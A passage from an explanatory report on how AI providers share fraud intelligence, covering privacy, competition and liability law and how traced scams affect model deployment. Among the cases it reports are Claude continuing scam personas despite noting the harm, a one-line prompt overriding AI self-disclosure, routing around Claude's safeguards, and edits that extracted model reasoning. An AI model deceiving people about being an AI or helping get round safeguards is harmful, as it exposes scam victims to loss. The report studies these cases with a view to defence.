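The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from knowingly disclosing their contents, except in listed circumstances. The ban covers disclosure to other companies as well as to the police. A provider may disclose contents if the sender or recipient consents, or if disclosure is necessary to protect its own rights or property. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, it may disclose them only to a government body. A separate exception for evidence of a crime allows disclosure only to the police, and only of contents the company came across inadvertently. That would be hard to show if an investigator had found them by searching the logs for scams.

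The exception for protecting a provider's own rights and property helps when someone abuses the provider's service. A company could argue that it needed to show a reseller's prompts to another lab to stop an attack on both. The argument is weaker when the disclosure would protect only another company's customers.

Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computers in mind. How it applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled, so a cautious lawyer will assume that prompts are protected. A chatbot company might count as a provider of computer processing, but the protection for that kind of service depends partly on whether the company may use the contents for other purposes, such as training its models.

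Under the same Act, a provider may give another private company other records, such as a customer's name, IP address or payment record, without a court order. It generally may not give them to the police without legal process unless an exception applies. American law therefore makes it easier for OpenAI to tell WhatsApp about a scammer's phone number than to tell the FBI, although privacy policies and state or foreign laws may still restrict sharing between companies.

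A victim faces none of these limits. She received the messages, so she can share them with anyone. When she reports a chat to the service that carried it, her consent lets that service share the contents too.

### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, and it gives suspected scammers the same rights as anyone else. An email address, phone number or IP address normally counts as such information, and a wallet address can too once somebody can connect it to its owner.

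A company needs a legal ground for sharing such data, usually "legitimate interests". The regulation's preamble names fraud prevention as an example, if the processing is strictly necessary. The company has to weigh its interest against those of the person whose data it shares, send only what the purpose requires, and keep the data accurate. It should normally tell people that it has passed on their data, with exceptions where a warning would defeat the purpose.

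Companies face a stricter rule for data about criminal offences, which they may process only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. The rule is unlikely to affect a list of domains, but it could well affect a list of names and dates of birth headed "known fraudsters". Whether companies can share such a list may differ between France and Poland because their national laws differ.

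Companies need a further justification to send data outside the EU. The European Commission has decided that British law protects data adequately, which covers transfers to Britain, where the Exchange is based. A similar decision covers American companies that have joined a transatlantic framework. For most other countries, the parties need standard contracts and an assessment of the local law, so sending data to Cambodian or Burmese police would be difficult.

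British law has become more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists preventing and detecting crime among its "recognised" legitimate interests, so a company sharing data on that basis no longer has to weigh its interests against those of the people the data is about. The company still has to show that the sharing is necessary.

These rules slow sharing without forbidding it, and they seem to hinder sharing across borders the most. PPC Land describes a study of 37 anti-fraud platforms by a research programme at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Of the anti-fraud leaders surveyed, 91% considered cross-border sharing essential, yet most of the platforms worked within one country.

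### Competition law

Competition law stops rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and it makes lawyers nervous whenever rivals exchange information. The main rules are the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in the EU. The legal risk comes from sharing information about prices, output, future plans and customers, and a competitor can learn almost nothing about these from scam domains. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. EU law also exempts agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary.

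AI companies take a greater risk when they agree on how to treat a customer than when they only share facts about it. If six companies agreed to ban any reseller that one of them had banned, the reseller could claim that its suppliers had organised a boycott. That claim is much weaker if each company receives the evidence and decides for itself. Separate decisions also give an innocent customer six chances of a fair hearing.

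The Forum built legal safeguards into its agreement for this reason, but its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies still need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control laws let them share (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked for clarity about when material that a company volunteers to a government agency might become public.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

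In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several of these obstacles. It lets private companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government, regardless of other laws. It also shields them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules and exempts that sharing from federal antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

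Companies cannot count on the Act's protection continuing, because Congress has renewed it only for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and extended it again in early 2026, until 30 September 2026. Anything a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected, but a company that wants to rely on it now has to confirm that Congress has passed a further extension.

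For fraud, the Act's definitions are a bigger problem than its expiry date. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm the security or availability of an information system or the information on it. That covers a phishing page that steals bank passwords, but it doesn't obviously cover persuading a widower to send his savings to a fake bullion dealer, because he logs in to his own bank and authorises the payment himself. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, which includes a lot of what scammers do with a chatbot.

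Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions that share information with each other about suspected money laundering, and Treasury guidance allows this to include the frauds that produced the money. A bank can therefore warn another bank about a mule account under legal protection. An AI provider can't use this protection because it isn't a financial institution.

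### Liability and secrecy

A company that wrongly calls a customer a fraudster may be sued for defamation or for the business the customer loses. The law in many countries gives some protection to honest warnings between parties with a shared interest, but a company may have to prove in court that it qualifies. The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* asks governments for "Good Samaritan" protection, which would shield companies that act in good faith. Broad protection would also make it harder for people wrongly accused by a careless company to get compensation.

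Receiving a warning can also create liability. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's material is generally not responsible for illegal material it doesn't know about. Once it has actual knowledge, it has to act quickly or it can lose that protection. A web host that receives reports of 10,000 suspected scam pages from the Exchange may have to decide what to do about each one within days, so some companies could sensibly prefer not to subscribe.

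Besides the risk of tipping off scammers, AI companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. Admitting to a large fraud problem is embarrassing, and they may have promised confidentiality. When a business builds a service on a model, European law often treats the AI company as a processor of that business's data, which it can use only as the business has instructed. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

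Outsiders can't easily tell whether the law stops a company from sharing or the company prefers secrecy, because a company that doesn't want to share can always cite privacy. In the WhatsApp and OpenAI cases, two large companies with good lawyers found a lawful way to exchange leads repeatedly, so the law can't be the only reason other companies share nothing.

### Do any laws require sharing?

Australia has gone furthest with its Scams Prevention Framework, enacted in February 2025, which requires companies in designated sectors to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, with maximum penalties above A$50 million. A regulated company that has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam must report useful intelligence about it to the competition and consumer regulator, which can pass it to others. The law also protects a company for up to 28 days while it investigates suspicious activity, if it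 blocks that activity in good faith and proportionately. This is close to the protection the Accord's signatories want.

The duties apply only to sectors that the government designates, starting with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms that offer social media, paid search advertising or direct messaging. Selling access to an AI model isn't on that list. Meta would have duties as the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, but a company that offered only a chatbot would have none unless the government added a new sector.

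The EU is taking a similar approach through payments. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that requires payment companies to share fraud information with each other. It also makes online platforms liable to those companies in some cases where a customer lost money to fraudulent content that the platform knew about and left up. The rules have a long transition period. They apply to payment companies and online platforms, so a firm that only provides a model would again not be covered, even if its model wrote the fraudulent advertisement.

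Both laws focus on companies that deal with the victim or handle the money, which is a reasonable place to start because those companies can stop a payment. But the laws leave AI providers free to decide whether to warn anyone.

### One scam account, item by item

Suppose an AI provider bans the account behind Alder Gold. The provider's file on the account contains the site's domain, a crypto wallet, the email address used to sign up, the prompts, and messages from a customer in Canada, which the scammer pasted in to get help replying.

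| Item | Who could use it | Main legal difficulty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Registrar, web host, browser makers, advertising platforms, the Exchange | Usually little | High, until the operator replaces it |
| Wallet address | Crypto exchanges, tracing firms, police | May be personal data in Europe | High if victims really pay into it |
| Hashed email address | Other AI providers, messaging services | Still personal data for anyone who can match it | Moderate |
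| Prompt text | Other AI providers, police with a warrant | Limits on disclosing contents | High for an AI provider, low for a bank |
| Victim's messages | Police, the victim's bank | Contents, and an innocent person's data | Very high if she is about to pay |

The domain is the easiest item to share because it is already public, it rarely identifies a person, and a browser can block it within hours. The wallet address takes more care because the provider first has to rule out dummy and shared addresses. An exchange that recognises the address can then warn customers who try to pay into it.

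The provider can hash the email address before sharing it. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that looks random, and the same text always gives the same string. Two companies can each hash their customers' addresses and compare the results, learning only which addresses they have in common. Changing one character of an address changes the whole hash, so the comparison will miss a scammer who signs up elsewhere with a new address.

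Hashing gives email addresses and phone numbers limited protection. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Phone numbers are even easier to recover, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and one good graphics card can hash them all within seconds. European law treats hashed data as personal for a recipient who can work out whom it refers to, which includes a recipient who finds a match.

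Prompts are the most valuable item for another AI provider and probably the hardest to share. They record how the operator works, and nobody outside the provider has them. But the finished sales pitch is public on Alder Gold's website, so the provider can send other companies a link and let them search their own outputs for the same words. It can also describe the operator's habits without quoting the prompts, such as always asking for a pitch, six customer reviews and a shipping notice in one request. Other companies can build detection rules from a description like that, much as Anthropic did with the Bangladeshi propagandist's script.

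The Canadian customer's messages would help least in finding the operator, but if they show that she plans to send $20,000 on Friday, a call to her bank might save the money. However, she never agreed to share anything with the AI provider, and the text the scammer pasted may not include her full name or the name of her bank. The emergency exception won't apply unless somebody's life or safety is in danger. The provider's best lawful option may be to give the scammer's phone number to the messaging service, which can warn everyone who has been talking to that number.

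For Alder Gold, it would therefore make sense to share the domain, the checked wallet, the scammer's phone number and a description of the operator's habits. The provider would not share the prompts, but should preserve them in case the police come with a warrant.

### How a false accusation can spread

Sharing can also multiply a mistake. Suppose the provider was wrong and the account belonged to a freelance translator Alder Gold had hired through a jobs website. The provider sends her hashed email address to five companies. Two of them ban her without looking further and report her to a common pool as a confirmed scammer. A sixth company finds three reports against her and concludes that the evidence is strong, although all three rest on the provider's original mistake.

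The likelihood ratios used earlier for matching websites show how misleading those reports are. Suppose the odds that a given customer is a scammer start at 1 to 1,000, and a careful company's report has a likelihood ratio of 100. One report raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent report would raise them to 10 to 1, or about 91%. But if the second company only copied the first, the probability stays at 9%. The sixth company can't tell these cases apart unless every report includes its source.

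Even a small error rate also produces many errors in a large pool of signals. If one in a thousand were wrong, a pool of 1.2 billion would contain 1.2 million wrong signals. A wrongly blocked domain could close a small shop for a week. A wrongly listed person might lose an email account, an advertising account and a bank account in the same month, with each company blaming the others.

Some people on the list would be correctly linked to fraud but not deserve to be listed. A trafficked worker, for example, may have opened accounts in his own name and used his own face for the identity check. If companies share those details as a fraudster's, he could be unable to open a bank account or get a phone contract after he escapes.

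Scammers can also feed a pool deliberately. A fraud group could easily report a rival, or a journalist who had exposed it.

No publicly known case involves a false accusation spreading between AI companies in this way. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the person accused would rarely learn which company first made the accusation.

The remedies are fairly ordinary. Companies can label each signal with its source, date, reason and expiry date, and recipients can treat it as grounds for checking their own records before banning anyone. If a provider has told others about an account and later reverses the ban, it needs to send all of them a retraction. European law already requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

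The Exchange has started to address accuracy. According to PPC Land, in June 2026 it added a tool that lets members report automatically, and in bulk, whether the signals they received turned out to be real fraud, along with dashboards that show contributors how their signals performed. But the feedback will mostly come from companies. The translator has no account on the Exchange and may not know it exists, so somebody at one of the six companies would have to read her appeal, believe it and tell the others.

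## Has tracing fraud to a model changed how models are deployed?

AI providers have mostly used what they learn from tracing fraud to close accounts and warn other companies. Deployment decisions cover whether a company offers a model, to whom, with what features and under what safeguards. Traced fraud has led to many small decisions of this kind, mostly bans, but no company is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because criminals had used an earlier one for fraud.

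### From a ban to a withheld model

One test of whether tracing made a difference is whether the company would have acted the same way without knowing that its model was involved. In most of the published cases, it couldn't have banned the accounts without first finding the scammers in its own records. GTG-15001, the Chinese dating-app studio, is a partial exception because most of its accounts came through resellers that Anthropic was acting against anyway. The studio would probably have lost many of those accounts even if nobody had noticed the deception.

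Adding a detector is a slightly bigger step. Anthropic began building a classifier in response to the 2025 extortion case, so tracing clearly led to that change, but the crime was data theft and blackmail rather than fraud. The evidence that fraud cases have led to similar changes is thinner. Anthropic wrote at the start of its September 2026 report that it had used what it learned in each case to strengthen its safeguards, but its account of GTG-15001 mentions only bans and sharing findings with other companies. OpenAI (2025) described a similar routine, in which its enforcement teams pass what they learn to its model safety teams. Neither statement links a specific scam to a specific change.

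A provider can also retrain a model to refuse more requests. In the seven fraud write-ups compared earlier, no company reported doing this because of the case it described. Retraining looks like a good response to GTG-15001, since Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning and still replied in character. Anthropic didn't say whether it has trained newer models to stop in such cases, or which version of Claude ran the personas. OpenAI's fraud write-ups also refer to ChatGPT without naming a version. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether current models still have the weaknesses that scammers exploited.

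OpenAI and Anthropic both check some customers' identities, but neither has given fraud as the main reason. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. It said a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, but did not mention scammers specifically. Anthropic checks identities when it sees signs of resale or use from unsupported countries, and describes these checks as part of its defence against companies that copy Claude. Both companies would probably have introduced their checks even if scammers had never used their models.

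A scam centre can pass an ID check cheaply. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identities used to set up social media profiles cost $70 to $100, which is at most about 1% of the Thai survivor's $9,500 daily quota. A check that also films the applicant is harder to pass with a bought ID, though a captive worker could still pass it.

The clearest recent case of traced misuse changing a product's features involves model copying. Anthropic found that companies were editing the text before Claude's reasoning to make the model reveal that reasoning, which they could then use to train their own models. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such edits. It had to know which model the copiers were using and how to design this restriction, and it also had a strong commercial reason to act.

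No AI provider is known to have withdrawn from Cambodia or Nigeria because of scam centres. Withdrawing would cut off millions of honest people, and many of the scammers could still get access because they already connect through VPNs.

Fear of fraud has delayed a model's release at least once. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, partly because people might use it to impersonate others and to mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI was acting on a prediction, since nobody had traced a scam to GPT-2. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

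### Why voice cloning has more limits

Companies have restricted voice cloning more than text generation, usually before anyone traced a crime to their models. Meta kept its Voicebox speech model private in 2023 because of the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave it only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent, and urged banks to stop using voice to verify customers' identities.

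ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, restricted access after tracing misuse. In January 2023, people used its new voice-cloning tool to fake recordings of celebrities reading offensive messages. The company found that most of the malicious recordings came from free, anonymous accounts, and it limited cloning to paying customers. It gave the misuse as its reason, and it needed its own records to identify the free accounts as the main source.

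A year later, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Pindrop, a voice security company, identified ElevenLabs' software as the likely source, and Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. Soon afterwards, ElevenLabs announced that it would block clones of leading candidates' voices in American and British elections. It presented this as preparation for the year's elections, so the robocall may only have hastened a step it was already considering.

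Neither incident was a scam for money. The limits that followed were easy to satisfy, because a fraudster can pay a few dollars a month. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning services and found that four of them, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

Voice cloning is still easier to restrict than text generation. A company can separate it from its other products and ask the person whose voice is being cloned to read a sentence aloud as proof of consent, but no comparable check exists for text such as a translated love letter.

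### How biology differs from fraud

Anthropic drew a much firmer conclusion about access from its biology cases than from its fraud cases. Its September 2026 report describes five groups or individuals whose research could have helped to make weapons, though Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling one such case "an incredibly nuanced situation".

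In the first two cases, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the most dangerous requests or confined the researcher to weak models. They did less in the other three. They allowed the grant application on smallpox's virus family because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour. They also did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep beginners from making known weapons. The same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison, and the text alone often didn't show which the researcher wanted.

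Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Tracing helped it reach that conclusion, a role tracing hasn't played for fraud. Anthropic knew which version of Claude each researcher had used, so it could compare what each version's safeguards had stopped.

Anthropic gave a reason other than these cases for at least one restriction. It put stronger biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 because its tests could no longer rule out that such a model would give a skilled researcher meaningful help. It also says other AI companies have taken similar steps with their biology capabilities. Anthropic might therefore have reached the same policy from test results alone.

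Fraud has the same problem of hidden intent. One message from a dating persona doesn't show whether the recipient knows the persona is artificial. But far more people have an honest reason to translate a message than to redesign a toxin, and one scam does much less damage than an epidemic. It would therefore be hard to justify making everyone who uses a model to translate prove their identity.

A provider could instead check only the customers whose use resembles a known case. Suppose it has a million API customers, 500 of whom run chatbots with more than 100 personas each. If each check takes an hour, checking everyone would take a million hours, but checking the 500 would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. The provider could ask each of them to show the finished app and what it tells users about its profiles. This check might well have caught GTG-15001 if the studio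 had bought access directly. But it mostly used resellers, so resellers would have to do the same check or lose their own access.

### What counts as a reason to hold back a model?

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the protections they plan before releasing a model. OpenAI's framework has never had a separate category for fraud, but its first version included a related one, persuasion. The other three were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each of the four risks from "low" to "critical".

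METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's rule based on those grades, which allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. A model one grade higher could therefore have been too risky to release unless safeguards lowered its score.

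One of the persuasion tests, MakeMePay, closely resembled a scam. In it, one model plays a con artist and tries to talk another model out of money. OpenAI reported the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's testing and safeguards. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, obtained a payment in more than half of its conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. Because the victim was a model, the result doesn't show how many people would have paid.

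OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. In the 2025 version, the company limits its closest tracking to capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The route to that harm must be plausible and measurable. The harm must also be new, meaning that people couldn't do the same thing at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

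OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and ordinary fraud wouldn't either. All the cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $17.7 billion, less than a tenth of the $200 billion threshold. Many losses go unreported, but AI would still have to cause an enormous increase in fraud to reach it. Scammers also ran romance and investment scams long before 2021, so OpenAI would have to show that AI had changed their scale or cost.

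OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Of these, only the investigations have much to do with fraud. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a question for society and regulators or for its usage rules. Evidence that a model is persuasive can still lead to bans, but it no longer counts towards blocking the model's release under this framework.

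OpenAI partly restored its coverage of persuasion in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It still bases its own decisions on the first framework. The table shows what each company's framework covers.

| Framework | Main dangers covered | Closest entry to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | None |
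| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation, with examples from propaganda and elections |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | None |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation in "high stakes contexts" |

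OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold than the older document. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A network that took $20,000 from each of 50,000 people would cause $1 billion in losses, but OpenAI doesn't say whether thousands of separate payments would count as one incident. The framework mentions theft only as something a model might do on its own after people lose control of it.

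OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for fraud, because a test can't easily reproduce a scam that lasts for months. But it means traced scams would mainly affect how OpenAI polices a model it has already released.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on catastrophic risks, and the company handles other risks through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Fraud is one of these other risks, so a scammer can lose access to Claude, but no amount of fraud would cross one of the scaling policy's thresholds.

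Google's wording could most easily be read to include fraud. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in important situations and cause harm on a severe scale. A model that could persuade large numbers of people to hand over their savings might fit that description, though Google doesn't give this example. Google told Axios that it had developed new tests for manipulation, some with human participants.

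Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets staff consider how often related misuse has happened, and how serious it was, when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Traced scams could therefore affect a release, but only if the model had first reached the manipulation threshold. In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks earlier. So far these cover weapons and misalignment, but not manipulation.

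Fraud does come up in more routine testing. OpenAI's system cards report how often a model refuses to help with non-violent crime, a category broad enough to include scams. These tests can show that a model refuses openly criminal requests, but they can't catch a scammer whose request looks harmless, such as asking for a warmer way to say good morning.

### How much does a model add to a scam?

A company deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how much more the model would help scammers than what they already have. The best-known recent experiments provide only part of that information.

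In September 2025 Reuters published a test of whether chatbots would help with phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up their details. According to International Finance, reporters asked six chatbots (Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini) to write emails designed to fool elderly Americans and to help plan the campaign, such as when to send the messages. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* quotes Fred Heiding, the Harvard researcher who designed the study with the reporters, as saying of the chatbots' safeguards that "you can always bypass these things."

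The team sent nine of the emails, written by five of the chatbots, to 108 volunteers from a retirement community and a computer club in California. About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked. Two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude drew clicks, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. The volunteers knew they had joined a study of phishing, which may have made them more careful.

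These results don't justify restricting Grok but not ChatGPT. Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters story, noted that the study didn't measure the chatbots' relative power to deceive. A dozen clicks across nine emails are too few to rank the chatbots, and the reporters chose which emails to send. The test shows that AI-written phishing can work, but because it included no human-written emails, it can't show whether AI-written phishing works better.

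Heiding had already compared AI with human writers. La Nación's *Los chatbots de IA están dispuestos a ayudar en estafas con "phishing"* describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT's emails fooled university students as effectively as human-written ones. In a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of those sent personalised emails that AI had researched and written clicked the link, as did 54% of those sent emails by human experts and 12% of a control group sent ordinary spam. AI's main benefit to a criminal who already employs good writers is therefore that it can produce many more such emails at much lower cost.

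Gressel and colleagues tested a longer deception in a week-long experiment, in which an AI partner persuaded more volunteers to install an app than human partners did. Ten of the 32 initial volunteers withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI partner's messages, and GPT-4o summarised earlier chats and handled other tasks. Other software split long replies into short messages, added small typing errors and delayed answers by a few minutes. The AI partner also started conversations when a volunteer had gone quiet.

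The volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI partner and rated it higher for emotional trust. One called it "almost addictive". But a plain chatbot that answered instantly in perfect paragraphs would probably have been recognizable as an AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from Claude rather than the software around it.

Neither the Reuters test nor this one compared a new model with the one it would replace, as a company would need to do when deciding whether to release it. The company could give trained staff no model, the old model or the new one, then have them make the same harmless request to different volunteers. If 20% of volunteers agreed when staff used the old model and 21% when they used the new one, withholding the new model would prevent little fraud. A rise to 60% would be alarming. Smaller differences take more volunteers to detect. For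 an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the company would need about 290 volunteers in each group, 13 times as many as completed the romance-scam experiment.

### If scammers can switch, does the model matter?

One reason to think it doesn't matter which model a scam used is that operators can easily replace it. Gressel and colleagues' agent switched automatically to GPT-4o when Claude was unavailable, and an operator could prepare for a ban in the same way. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. The developers of the biology platform that Anthropic banned wrote an automated test that sent forbidden questions through their system and failed if any reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

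Individual messages also give providers little to act on. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and none flagged a single conversation. Friendly questions about someone's day aren't harmful in themselves. If every company's filter misses the same conversation, learning which company's model wrote it may seem to change little.

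But nobody can find out which safeguard failed without identifying the model. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the two models in the experiment to disclose that they were AI, but one sentence telling them to have a realistic conversation "without revealing you're an AI" overrode this training. Only those companies can fix the weakness in the models they host, and the researchers reported it to all the major vendors. A fix wouldn't affect scammers who run an open-weight model privately, but it could protect the many people targeted by scammers who still use a commercial service.

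Model attribution also matters for deciding who is responsible. Suppose a pensioner loses her savings to Alder Gold, the invented bullion dealer, after reading a sales pitch written by an AI company's model. She might have a reasonable complaint against the company if it had already received three warnings about the account, but a much weaker one if it first heard of Alder Gold from her. As long as nobody knows which model wrote the pitch, every provider can blame the others, and she can't find out what any of them knew.

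The ease of switching is a good argument against withholding a model just because it writes fluent Japanese, since scammers have many alternatives and honest users would lose a useful tool. It is a weaker argument against fixing a disclosure rule or checking customers with hundreds of personas, because those measures don't burden most honest users.

Some companies' frameworks include a version of the argument. Google can count the availability of similar models with weaker safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly, remains more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. But every company can reason this way, and if each of six providers does nothing because scammers could go to the other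 five, scammers can use all six. Anthropic makes a similar point about catastrophic risks in its policy, warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Pressure from regulators

A regulator can require the same safeguard of several companies at once, which makes it harder for fraudsters to switch to another company's model. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service. The FTC sought to remove Rytr's tool for generating customer reviews because it could help people deceive consumers. It alleged that the tool added specific details users hadn't supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews.

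Rytr agreed to stop offering the tool. Two of the five FTC commissioners objected, partly because the complaint didn't identify any fake review that a subscriber had actually posted. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled the order, saying it unjustifiably burdened AI innovation. The case shows that a regulator can force a company to drop a feature, but it was based on what customers might do with the reviews rather than on a traced scam.

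In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from keeping users engaged. Its main concern was harm to children and teenagers, and it didn't list fraud by the companies' customers among its subjects. It also asked how the companies develop and approve their chatbots' characters, a question that would also apply to GTG-15001's personas. The orders were part of a study and didn't by themselves require any company to change a model.
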